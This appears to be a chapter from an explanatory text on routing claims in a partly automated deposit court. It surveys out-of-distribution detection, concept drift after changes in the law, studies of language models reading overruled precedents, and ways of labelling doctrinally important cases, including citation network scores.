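Abstention and deferral both start from a prediction about who should win. A router can also check, without predicting the outcome, whether a new case file resembles the files its model was trained on. If it doesn't, the model's answer and confidence are hard to trust because nobody has tested them on files of that kind. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the distribution is the population of cases that the training files came from. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest sending OOD inputs to human review or another fallback. A two-track court would send them to a human judge.

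### New populations and new labels

Much of this research concerns semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes missing from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained to label pictures as cats or dogs. It must mislabel a picture of an aeroplane, because neither label fits. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different from the training data but the old labels still apply, as with a cartoon of a cat.

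*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) divides OOD inputs into far and near. Far-OOD inputs come from another domain. Near-OOD inputs come from the same domain but belong to different classes, and they are usually harder to detect. For the deposit court, a patent application would be far OOD and a dispute about the deposit on a rented boat would be near OOD.

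These definitions fit legal novelty badly. The deposit court's model has two labels, "tenant" and "landlord", and the phone-lock claim will end with one of them, however new its legal question is. The claim would belong to a new class only if the court labelled its files by the legal question they raise, and someone would then have to write a list of those questions and keep it up to date.

### Five ways to score a file

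An OOD detector scores each file and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, a confidence measure that Santosh and colleagues tested on human rights cases. If the probability of the model's top prediction falls below the threshold, the detector treats the file as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues note that this method remains competitive with more elaborate ones.

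An energy score uses the model's raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0. The energy score also reflects how large the raw scores are, and lower ones mark a case as more likely to be unlike the training data.

Distance-based scores use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a file's embedding is from the average embedding of the training files, relative to how much those embeddings vary in each direction. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the file's embedding is from that of a nearby training file, such as the tenth-closest. This can help when the training files form separate clusters, because a file halfway between two clusters may be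 close to the overall average but unlike any training file.

The fifth score is text likelihood, the probability that a language model gives to the words in the file. Unlikely text counts as unfamiliar. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) describe a version that compares the likelihoods from a general model and a model fine-tuned on ordinary inputs, but they think it requires too much computation because it runs two models.

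### Scoring the llama file

Suppose the court runs a Mahalanobis detector on the claim about the llama that wrecked a kitchen. An embedding model first converts the file into numbers. A real embedding might have a thousand numbers, but this example uses two. Across the court's old files, the first number averages 10 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

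The llama file's embedding is (12, 7), so each number is 2 above average. The detector divides each difference by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them:

squared distance = (2 ÷ 4)² + (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 0.25 + 16 = 16.25

This assumes that the two numbers vary independently. The general formula is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the file's embedding, μ is the average embedding and Σ is a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

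| File | Embedding | Ordinary distance from average | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama claim | (12, 7) | 2.8 | 16.25 |
| Long claim about repairs | (16, 5) | 6.0 | 2.25 |

Ordinary distance makes the repairs claim look more unusual, but old files often differ that much in the first number and rarely differ by 2 in the second. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the files usually vary, and it did much better than ordinary distance when Ganguly and colleagues used distances to separate toxic text from safe text.

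The court still needs a threshold. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice, which lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. If both numbers in the example follow bell curves, that threshold is a squared distance of about 6. The llama claim's squared distance is larger, so the claim goes to a judge even though existing law settles it.

By design, this threshold also flags 5% of ordinary files. In a court with 100,000 claims a year, that is 5,000, enough to fill the judges' time even if no unfamiliar cases arrived. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* that thresholds are hard to set because nobody knows in advance what share of inputs will come from unknown classes.

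Researchers therefore often compare detectors across all thresholds using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a random OOD input a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

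A court's workload depends on how rare OOD inputs are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector caught nine of the ten claims a year in which the law ought to change, while also flagging 5% of the rest, or about 5,000 claims. It would catch 18 times as many of the ten as choosing 5,000 claims at random would, but judges would still have to recognise those nine among the flagged files, most of them routine.

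### What the detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a trained classifier cannot reliably identify cases unlike the training data, because they do not test whether an input comes from a new population. Distance-based detectors measure how unusual an input's features are, where features are the numbers a network computes just before it assigns a label. Detectors that use softmax or energy measure the model's uncertainty about which label to assign.

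The clearest example from Li and colleagues is a small network trained to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used Mahalanobis distance to try to detect pictures of dogs, which the network had never seen. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats.

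A better distance formula would not have helped much if the features lacked the necessary information. To measure how often that happens, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features. A real detector never gets such labels, so if even the oracle can't separate the two groups, no detector using those features can. On a difficult near-OOD test, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect with the largest model, which was trained on an internet-scale set of images.

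The detector often failed to use information that was present in the features. Choosing the most useful features for a particular OOD collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features made the detector worse at detecting other collections. A court would have the same problem, because it would need to know what kind of novelty to expect before it could choose the right features.

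Uncertainty about labels is a misleading sign of novelty because a model can be unsure about familiar cases and confident about unfamiliar ones. A photograph that contains several objects can leave a model unsure even though it has seen many such photographs, just as the stained carpet leaves the deposit model unsure about a familiar kind of dispute. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar examples, detectors based on uncertainty failed to flag more than 92% of examples from each of two other collections. However, one of those collections uses the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly.

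Adding a class for "anything else" works only if the court can supply the right examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The model put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Combining many models to estimate uncertainty has a different weakness. The models become more confident in what they have learned as the training data grows, even if the data contains nothing about the new class.

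Text likelihood avoids classifiers, but it measures only how common a text is in the old population. To tell whether a file comes from a new population, the court also needs to know how common such files are there:

evidence for a new population = probability of the file in the new population ÷ probability in the old one

Suppose phone locks appear in one in 1,000 old claims and one in 20 new claims. The ratio is 50, which is strong evidence that the population has changed. If llamas appear in one in ten million of both old and new claims, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence of a change. Judged by likelihood alone, the llama claim would still look more suspicious.

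### Better tests and newer text methods

Some poor results come from the test rather than the detector. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tried to detect memos in a standard collection of documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than guessing. Memos were in both the model's training data and the detector's examples of familiar documents, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A court could make the same mistake by testing its detector on the first phone-lock claim while leaving later ones in the reference files.

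The corrected tests otherwise support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without this leak, a classifier given labelled examples could tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without labels did as well as this classifier. For online posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) give a mathematical reason for such failures, which they call label blindness. Suppose a network is trained on a task that doesn't require the information that distinguishes the classes. If it keeps only what the task requires, its features will contain none of that information, so a detector built on them must fail. The proof assumes that the task and the labels are completely independent, which is unlikely in law because legal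 questions affect the words in a file.

Their experiments show that a weaker version of the problem is common. They hid a quarter of the classes during training and then tried to detect them. On photographs of faces, classified by expressions such as anger and fear, detectors trained without labels scored between 0.46 and 0.55, while a simple softmax detector trained with labels scored 0.71. On car models, a detector pretrained on captioned images scored 0.81, probably because many captions named the make and model. It did much worse on expressions, which the captions described less consistently. A language model trained on headnotes and commentary that name the legal issue in each case may therefore have more useful features than one trained only to group files by topic.

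Newer text methods have produced much better results, especially on far-OOD inputs. Hofmann and colleagues note that many detectors average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, which can hide a few unusual ones, so their method learns to give some tokens more weight. Abbas and colleagues had Llama 3 write synthetic OOD examples and used them to train a classifier with an extra class. The table compares both methods with older ones (Mahalanobis distance in the first two rows, maximum softmax probability in the others).

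| Familiar text | Text to detect | Older score (AUROC) | New method (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| BBC news | Reddit posts | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Exchanges about nonviolent unethical behaviour | Exchanges involving discrimination or hate speech | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The last row is the closest to a legal question, because the texts are of the same kind and differ mainly in the category of harm. A classifier trained on real examples of the unfamiliar category reached 0.86, so the synthetic examples recovered only part of the difference. A court could ask a language model to invent novel deposit claims, but it would be relying on those claims to cover the kinds of novelty that appear in real ones.

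Ganguly and colleagues' method learns only from safe prompts, so it doesn't need invented examples. When set to catch 95% of a collection of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, while the best alternative wrongly flagged 75%. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions to a chatbot, which read differently from tweets, offensive or not, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tweets.

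### Two claims about deposits

Suppose the deposit court receives two claims. In the first, a tenant has rented a converted lighthouse and brewed beer in the lamp room. A tank burst and cracked an antique lens. The landlord deducts the repair cost from the deposit and submits a 40-page report by a marine engineer, half of it in Norwegian. The tenant admits causing the damage and accepts the repair cost. The landlord wins because tenants must pay for damage they cause.

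The second claim is about a one-bedroom flat whose landlord repaid the deposit 39 days after getting the keys back. The lease is a standard form with one added sentence: "The tenant accepts repayment within 60 days." The statute doesn't address whether a tenant can agree to a limit longer than 30 days, and no court has decided the point. If the sentence is valid, every landlord can add it to the next lease, and the statutory deadline will have little effect.

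A detector would probably flag the lighthouse case because of its rare vocabulary, long report, foreign language and unfamiliar industry. *Caveat Lector* (2024) notes that even legal texts differ greatly in the words they use, as tax statutes and leases do. Flagging the case could help somewhat, because a judge might catch a misreading of the engineer's report. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that language models can get abruptly worse on highly specialised jargon. But the judge would have no new legal question to answer.

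A detector would probably classify the flat's file as ordinary. If the file has 3,000 tokens and the added sentence has ten, a detector that averages token embeddings gives the sentence about 0.3% of the weight. Giving unusual tokens more weight might not help, because "repayment" and "60 days" are common in leases. The sentence is important because it conflicts with a statute, and the detector doesn't compare the two.

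Models that read images have a comparable weakness. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that answer questions about pictures. The models did notably worse on objects that weren't the main subject or had an unusual form, even when the objects belonged to common kinds.

The phone-lock claim falls between the lighthouse and the flat. A detector might flag the first few files because they would contain new words, such as the name of the app. Costache and colleagues give a similar example from journalism, where articles about COVID-19 could not appear in any collection made before the outbreak. But once the court adds a few hundred phone-lock files to its reference collection, the next one will look familiar, even if no appeal court has decided when the 30 days start. The wife's claim under the 1950s precedent would look familiar from the beginning.

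No study appears to have tested whether OOD detectors find cases that raise new legal questions. The closest is *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), which uses 27 collections of text, including Swiss court judgments. Its best method reached an average AUROC of 0.99, but the task was to tell one collection from another, and some of the other collections contained film reviews or tweets. A direct test would need pairs of files, like those for the two flats, that match in topic, length and style but where only one raises an open question.

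Looking for unfamiliar legal reasons may be more promising than looking for unfamiliar text. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, 2024) used a language model to identify the factors that matter in a body of cases without giving it a list. A router could do the same for each new file and escalate any claim with a factor missing from the court's list. This might catch the 60-day sentence if the model recognised it as legally important.

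### What a language model has already read

OOD detection assumes that the court knows which population the model's training data came from. For a small classifier trained on 10,000 deposit files, that population is clear. A general language model may have been trained on most published judgments, along with statutes, textbooks, news and arguments on internet forums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to say what the training data covers. Lin and colleagues write that outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading image-and-text models, and that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar becomes "ill-defined" when there is no fixed list of possible categories.

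Researchers can draw a clear boundary around a model's training data by training the model themselves on a restricted dataset. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on simple generated stories that were expected to contain no spelling mistakes, so text with typos was clearly outside its training data. A court can't draw such a clear boundary for a commercial model already trained on much of the law.

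The court could instead measure a new claim's familiarity by its distance from claims the court has already decided, using the language model only to compute the embeddings. The result would depend on which past claims the court chose. A claim about a rented houseboat may be unusual among last year's deposit claims but ordinary among 20 years of property disputes.

Fine-tuning the model on those files might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on familiar inputs could improve detection. Ganguly and colleagues cite other work suggesting that fine-tuning for a particular task breaks up the clusters that make unfamiliar text easy to spot.

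Even a complete list of the model's training data would not show which legal questions were settled. The data may omit a question that a small tribunal settled long ago in an unpublished decision, yet include many discussions of an open one, because lawyers write most about points that courts haven't decided. If lawyers have argued for years in law journals about whether tenants can waive the 30-day limit, and the model was trained on those journals, the sentence in the flat's lease will closely resemble text in the training data.

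## When the law changes after training

A router that checks whether new files resemble old ones can miss a change in the law, because the files may stay the same when the law changes. Statisticians distinguish two ways a model goes out of date. Let x be the case file and y the right outcome. Under covariate shift, the court gets a different mix of files, so P(x) changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given file, P(y|x), stays the same. Under concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same file calls for a different outcome.

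The deposit court would see covariate shift if a university opened nearby and claims about shared student flats rose from 5% to 30% of its cases. Suppose the model decides 80% of those claims correctly and 95% of all others. Its overall accuracy falls from about 94% to 90.5%, although no rule has changed and the model is as accurate on each kind of claim as before.

Concept drift would occur if the appeal court overruled its keys precedent and held that the 30 days run from the end of the lease. Suppose a lease ends on 1 June, the tenant returns the keys on 10 June and the landlord repays the deposit on 5 July. The landlord is in time under the old rule, because he repaid 25 days after the tenant returned the keys, but he owes double under the new one, because he repaid 34 days after the lease ended.

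Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) give an example in *NitiBench+*, a collection of Thai court decisions for testing language models. A woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a sister would now win on the same facts.

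Researchers who study language models use the terms more loosely. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, count new words such as "covidiot" as a source of concept drift, though a new word mainly changes P(x). Concept drift reported in court decisions may therefore not involve any change in the law.

### The day after an overruling

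Out-of-distribution detectors compute a score from the file alone. If an overruling leaves the mix of files unchanged, a detector that flagged 5% of files before it will still flag 5% afterward, and they will be the same kinds of file. The model's confidence also depends only on the file, so it doesn't change either, and a conformal guarantee fails without any warning.

The files will eventually change as landlords start paying sooner and lawyers cite the new judgment. But the deposit court's machine decides about 1,800 claims a week, so if the overruling reverses the correct answer in 4% of them, each week of delay adds about 70 wrong decisions.

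A language model that gets the current law along with each file can avoid this, but only if someone notices the new judgment and adds it.

### Outcomes, appeals and citations

The court can detect an overruling by comparing the machine's decisions with judges' decisions on the same claims. Escalated claims are a poor sample for this because the router selects them for being unusual, while an overruled rule causes most harm in routine claims. The court would therefore need to send judges a random sample of routine claims.

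Suppose the court sends judges 200 claims a month, and they normally disagree with the machine on 5% of them, or ten claims. After the overruling, they would disagree on about 17. Without a change in the law, chance would produce 17 or more disagreements in about one month in 40, so the court would have fairly good evidence of the change within a month. But reviewing the extra 2,400 claims a year would take almost half of the judges' time.

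Appeals provide a check without using the trial judges' time. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. A rise in that rate could show that the machine is applying outdated law, but appeals take months, and few people will appeal a dispute over a £200 carpet.

Monitoring new statutes and judgments is faster. Lawyers already pay for citators, services such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors track how later courts treat each precedent and flag the ones that may no longer be good law. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two studies in which citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

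Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could do the editors' work. For each of 239 citations, they gave the models the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79% of the time. It recognised 21 of the 30 precedents that a court had invalidated. The task was easier than finding a few overrulings among thousands of neutral citations, because commercial services had already flagged every citation as negative.

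An incomplete citator can also cause a model to miss outdated citations that it would have caught without one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that checked whether a cited document was still in force. They did very well when the official record was correct. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the models caught markedly fewer citations to the replaced documents than when they had only the texts, and usually didn't mention a problem. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete mostly fixed this for three of the four models, but also brought back their false alarms.

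### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

The largest drops in model performance over time were on Ukrainian court decisions. For *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) collected 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, after Russia annexed Crimea; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion. The models predicted from the facts whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

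Ovcharov used four versions of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. Two were general-purpose models of different sizes, and two had extra training on legal texts. Ovcharov trained each version on one period and tested it on all three. The scores are macro-F1. For each outcome, this measure combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual instances the model found. It then averages the results, giving each outcome equal weight. Random guessing would score about 33. The table shows scores for the smaller general-purpose model.

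| Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on the oldest cases lost 20 points on the newest ones. The larger general-purpose model lost 27, while the two legal models started lower and lost 11 and 12. General-purpose models trained on the newest cases scored about as well on the oldest cases as models trained on those older cases.

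Ovcharov suggests that the difference arises because legal language is additive. Wartime courts still apply many pre-war statutes, so a model trained on recent decisions learns from both old and new law, while one trained on pre-war decisions has no examples of martial law.

The 20-point loss overstates how outdated the old model was, because the newest cases were harder for every model. Even the version trained on them scored only 60.3. By that comparison, about 13 of the 20 points came from training on the wrong period and 7 from harder cases.

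The neural models were also weak. Their input was limited to 512 tokens per case, and their tokenizer splits Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces, so the input may have covered only the first few hundred words. A word-count model given the full text averaged 79.8 when trained and tested on the same period, compared with 64.7 for the best neural model. Ovcharov suggests that it picked up phrases that state the outcome. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), an earlier paper by Ovcharov, reports that the word-count model also lost 27.9 points between the oldest and newest periods. Short inputs therefore can't fully explain the decline.

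### Retraining, and where the new labels come from

Retraining helped when it followed chronological order. Ovcharov trained the larger general-purpose model on the three periods from oldest to newest. Its score on the newest cases rose from 42 to 61, and its score on the oldest went from 70 to 72. Training in reverse order lowered its score on the newest cases by 12 points. One of the legal models lost about 6 points on the oldest cases even when trained in chronological order. Each result comes from only one or two runs, and Ovcharov didn't compare them with training on all three periods mixed together.

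*ChronosLex* (2024) had proposed the same sequence for legal classifiers, on the theory that the most recent cases contain hints of the next shift. It also warned that a model must balance new knowledge against old. That balance matters to courts because claims about events before a change in the law can keep arriving for years.

The deposit court would struggle to get enough new examples. Ovcharov's models trained on 120,000 decisions from the newest period, while the court's judges decide 5,000 claims a year, mostly ones the router flagged as unusual. The machine's own decisions are plentiful, but training on them would teach it to repeat the old rule.

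### Separating the causes

Studies of the European Court of Human Rights also find that models do worse on later cases. In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict which articles of the Convention a state had violated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.796 when they split the cases at random, so that training and test cases came from the same years, but 0.677 when they trained it on earlier cases and tested it on later ones. Many published accuracy figures for legal prediction come from random splits, so they may overstate how well a model would do on future cases.

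Cao and colleagues recovered about a third of the difference with a system that retrieves similar precedents and adjusts its predictions for the date. The system lowers a precedent's similarity score as the precedent ages. This makes sense if recent cases are better guides on average, but it also lowers the score of an old landmark case that still governs.

Finding precedents also gets harder over time. In *ECtHR-PCR*, Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024) trained neural search models to find the judgments that the court would cite, given only the facts of a case. Between 2018 and 2022, the performance of these models declined more than that of keyword search, because judges increasingly cited cases that were newer than the training data. A router that relied on such a model could miss the judgment that changed the law.

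A drop in accuracy can have at least four legal causes, which call for different responses.

| Cause | Example in the deposit court | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature cuts the 30 days to 14 | Concept drift |
| New kind of dispute | Landlords replace keys with phone locks | Covariate shift |
| New wording | A new claim form asks for the facts in a different order | Covariate shift |
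| Changed doctrine | The appeal court overrules the keys precedent | Concept drift |

The Ukrainian results combine all four causes with a fifth, the way Ovcharov chose the cases. Courts dismissed 22% of the claims in the oldest set, but Ovcharov balanced the later sets so that each outcome made up a third. A model that had learned to expect few dismissals would predict too few in the later sets, and the score for dismissals did fall the most. Ovcharov also attributes part of the decline to new offences such as collaborating with the enemy, although the collection has no criminal cases.

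At the European court, new statutes probably explain little of the loss, since the wording of the main Convention rights has barely changed. The loss could come from new doctrine, but also from new kinds of complaint or a different style of writing up the facts.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues isolated one cause by changing only the text of the law in each case. They gave 13 models the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. A panel of language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use.

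In 428 cases, a later amendment had changed the relevant rule, and reading the current text lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points on average. In another 331, the amendment had changed only the wording, for instance by replacing "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce, and reading the current text did not lower the scores.

The size of an edit didn't show whether it was harmless. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act removed a protection for some buyers by changing a single cross-reference. A monitor that compared old and new statutes word by word would flag all 759 cases, 44% of them unnecessarily. Filtering out small edits could remove the bankruptcy case and keep long but harmless rewrites. The same design could test changes in doctrine by giving models either a precedent or the judgment that overruled it.

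### Watching a concept change shape

Accuracy figures show that something has changed but not what. In *Detecting Change in Legal Concepts* (1995), Edwina Rissland and Timur Friedman tried to track the change itself. They studied American personal bankruptcy, where a debtor who wants to repay creditors over several years must propose a repayment plan in "good faith". The statute doesn't define the phrase, so courts worked out its meaning case by case.

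Rissland and Friedman represented the concept as a decision tree, a series of questions about a case that leads to an outcome. A program learned a tree from past cases, then learned new trees as it took in further cases in the order courts had decided them. Rissland and Friedman measured how much the structure changed from each tree to the next. A stable structure suggests that the concept is settled, while repeated changes suggest that courts are using different criteria.

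In the deposit court, the first question in the tree might be whether the landlord took more than 30 days after getting the keys. Some months after the overruling, the first question would become whether he took more than 30 days after the lease ended. A court official could tell from the new question which rule had changed, but couldn't tell that from a fall in accuracy from 95% to 91%.

The method needs a steady supply of new human decisions, and someone has to describe each case with a fixed list of features. If the list leaves out the date the lease ended, the tree can't use it. Trees learned from a small number of cases can also change a lot when a few more are added, even if the law hasn't changed.

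### Language models and overruled precedents

Modern language models can read an opinion directly, so they do not need a list of features. They are very good at classifying single sentences. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), models fine-tuned on 2,000 sentences from judicial opinions learned to identify the ones that overruled earlier law. But the other sentences were chosen at random, so a model could do well by relying on a few words that are typical of overruling.

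Whole opinions were much harder for the models of 2025. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested models on 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. The median opinion was about 17,600 words. Given the full text, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named everything the decision had overruled 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954, but only 35% on the 17 from before 1882.

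Zhang and colleagues also named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, which was always true. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes 42% of the time and usually answered "unknown" otherwise, while GPT-5 answered yes 75% of the time and no in 55 cases. A router could escalate a case when the model answers "unknown", but if the model answered no, the machine would go on applying an overruled precedent. Newer models would probably do better. The test measures reading, though, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can identify an overruling without being given the opinion.

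Models can also apply new law too readily. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which provisions applied to cases decided between 2022 and 2024. Every model scored above 70% when the new Code governed and below 25% when an older statute did.

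The models mostly knew the law. When asked directly, they correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or from an older statute at least 88% of the time. Prompting them to consider which version applied raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 11%. If the legislature cut the deadline for returning deposits to 14 days, a model that applied new law to old cases might penalise landlords who had repaid on day 20 while the old limit was still in force.

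### Before anyone has changed the law

All these methods respond to something people have already done. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) notes that two systems for keeping legal models up to date, *ChronosLex* and LexTempus, "remain reactive" because they adapt only after new statutes or interpretations appear. When the claim that will overturn the keys precedent reaches the deposit court, no statute has changed, no judgment has criticised the rule, and judges still agree with the machine. The overruling may later become a training label, but it can't help route the claim that produced it.

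In 1995 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner described "red flags" in case law, signs that a stable period was ending and that courts were likely to refine or overturn a precedent. A router could check for these signs and send claims that depend on a weakening rule to human judges. This would be more useful than waiting until a court overturns the rule, but the signs appear only if human judges keep hearing cases under the rule and some of them resist it.

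A mostly automated court would produce very few such signs. Suppose 20 claims a year resemble the wife's claim under the 1950s precedent, and one judge in ten would look for a way around that precedent. The monthly sample of 200 claims covers about 2.5% of the claims the machine decides, so judges would see one of these 20 claims every two years, and the first sign of resistance would take about 20 years to appear.

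## Labelling past cases as doctrinally important

A court could train a model on past cases that changed the law and use it to find similar new files, instead of waiting 20 years for a judge to resist a rule. Each past case would need a label showing whether the decision created, extended, narrowed or overruled a rule. Courts rarely record this directly, so researchers use substitutes.

| Label | What it measures | When it becomes available |
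|---|---|---|
| The court's own importance rating | What senior judges think the judgment adds to the case law | Usually within months |
| Publication as a leading decision | Whether the court thinks the judgment deserves special notice | Within about a year |
| Citation count | How often later judgments mention the case | After several years, and it keeps changing |
| Network score | How often well-grounded judgments mention the case | Peaks after about 25 years on average |
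| List of overrulings | Whether the judgment expressly discarded an earlier one | On the day of the judgment |

All five depend on a finished judgment, usually from a top court. The deposit court's router reads trial files, so someone would have to trace each important appeal judgment back to the claim that started it.

### Ratings by the court itself

The European Court of Human Rights sorts its cases into four levels of importance. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) reports that a collection of about 11,500 cases had 1,096 at the top level, known as key cases, and 6,496 at the bottom. The Bureau, a committee of the court's senior judges, selects key cases every quarter (European Court of Human Rights, *List of cases recommended by the Jurisconsult and approved by the Bureau*, 2023). It acts on the advice of the Jurisconsult, the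 official who watches for conflicts in the case law.

The court has changed its selection criteria. ECHR Blog (2012) reported that the court had narrowed its policy on which judgments to include in its official reports, and that the Jurisconsult had made a "more fine-tuned selection" going back to 2007. From 2026, the Bureau may also choose cases of significant general or national interest, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Selection of Key Cases*. A key case from 2026 may therefore have attracted attention without adding to the law, so the label would mean different things in a model's training data if the data covered both periods.

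Chalkidis and colleagues trained models to predict the rating from the facts of a case. Their best model was off by 0.44 levels on average, which is worse than the 0.37 achieved by giving every case the most common rating. But that baseline misses every important case, and the model's ratings correlated moderately with the court's (0.53). The researchers concluded that the facts alone are not enough, and that importance may also depend on background knowledge, such as how rarely the court finds a violation of a particular article.

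*Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) found that features of the arguments in the finished judgment could not reliably separate the importance levels either. The most useful feature for telling key cases from unimportant ones was the share of arguments attributed to a chamber of the court or to the commission that used to screen applications. This may be because a judgment discusses an earlier chamber ruling when the case has gone on to the Grand Chamber. If so, the feature mostly identifies cases that people had already picked out.

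The court can assign one label before judgment. It can classify a pending application as an "impact" case, for instance because it raises an emerging or otherwise significant human rights issue. Strasbourg Observers (2021) criticised the court for denying priority to a group of academics whose applications, lodged in 2017, concerned freedom of expression. A router also has to act before judgment, so the timing of this label would suit it better than that of the other five. But the label reflects officials' expectations, so a model trained on it would learn to imitate those officials, including their mistakes.

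### From citations to a network score

A plain citation count gives a citation in a minor ruling the same weight as one in a major ruling. *Network Analysis and the Law* (Fowler, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) addressed this with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed for searching the web. The study covered 26,681 majority opinions that the US Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005.

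The method gives each opinion two scores. Its authority score is high if opinions with high hub scores cite it, and its hub score is high if it cites opinions with high authority scores. Because each score depends on the other, a computer has to work them out in rounds:

1. Give every opinion a hub score of 1.
2. Set each opinion's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of the opinions that cite it.
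3. Set each opinion's hub score to the sum of the authority scores of the opinions it cites.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle, rescaling them so that the squares of each type of score add up to 1.

Fowler and colleagues illustrate the scores with five abortion decisions, each citing all the earlier ones. The table shows the first rounds of the calculation, and its last column gives the authority scores they report.

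| Decision | Authority, round 1 | Hub, round 1 | Authority, round 2 | Round 2, rescaled | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe* (1973) | 4 | 0 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| *Akron* (1983) | 3 | 4 | 26 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| *Thornburgh* (1986) | 2 | 7 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| *Webster* (1989) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| *Casey* (1992) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Roe* gets an authority score of 30 in the second round because the other four decisions cite it, and their hub scores of 4, 7, 9 and 10 add up to 30. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever the opinion in a row cites the opinion in a column, and 0 elsewhere. The final authority scores x satisfy AᵀAx = λx, where λ is a constant.

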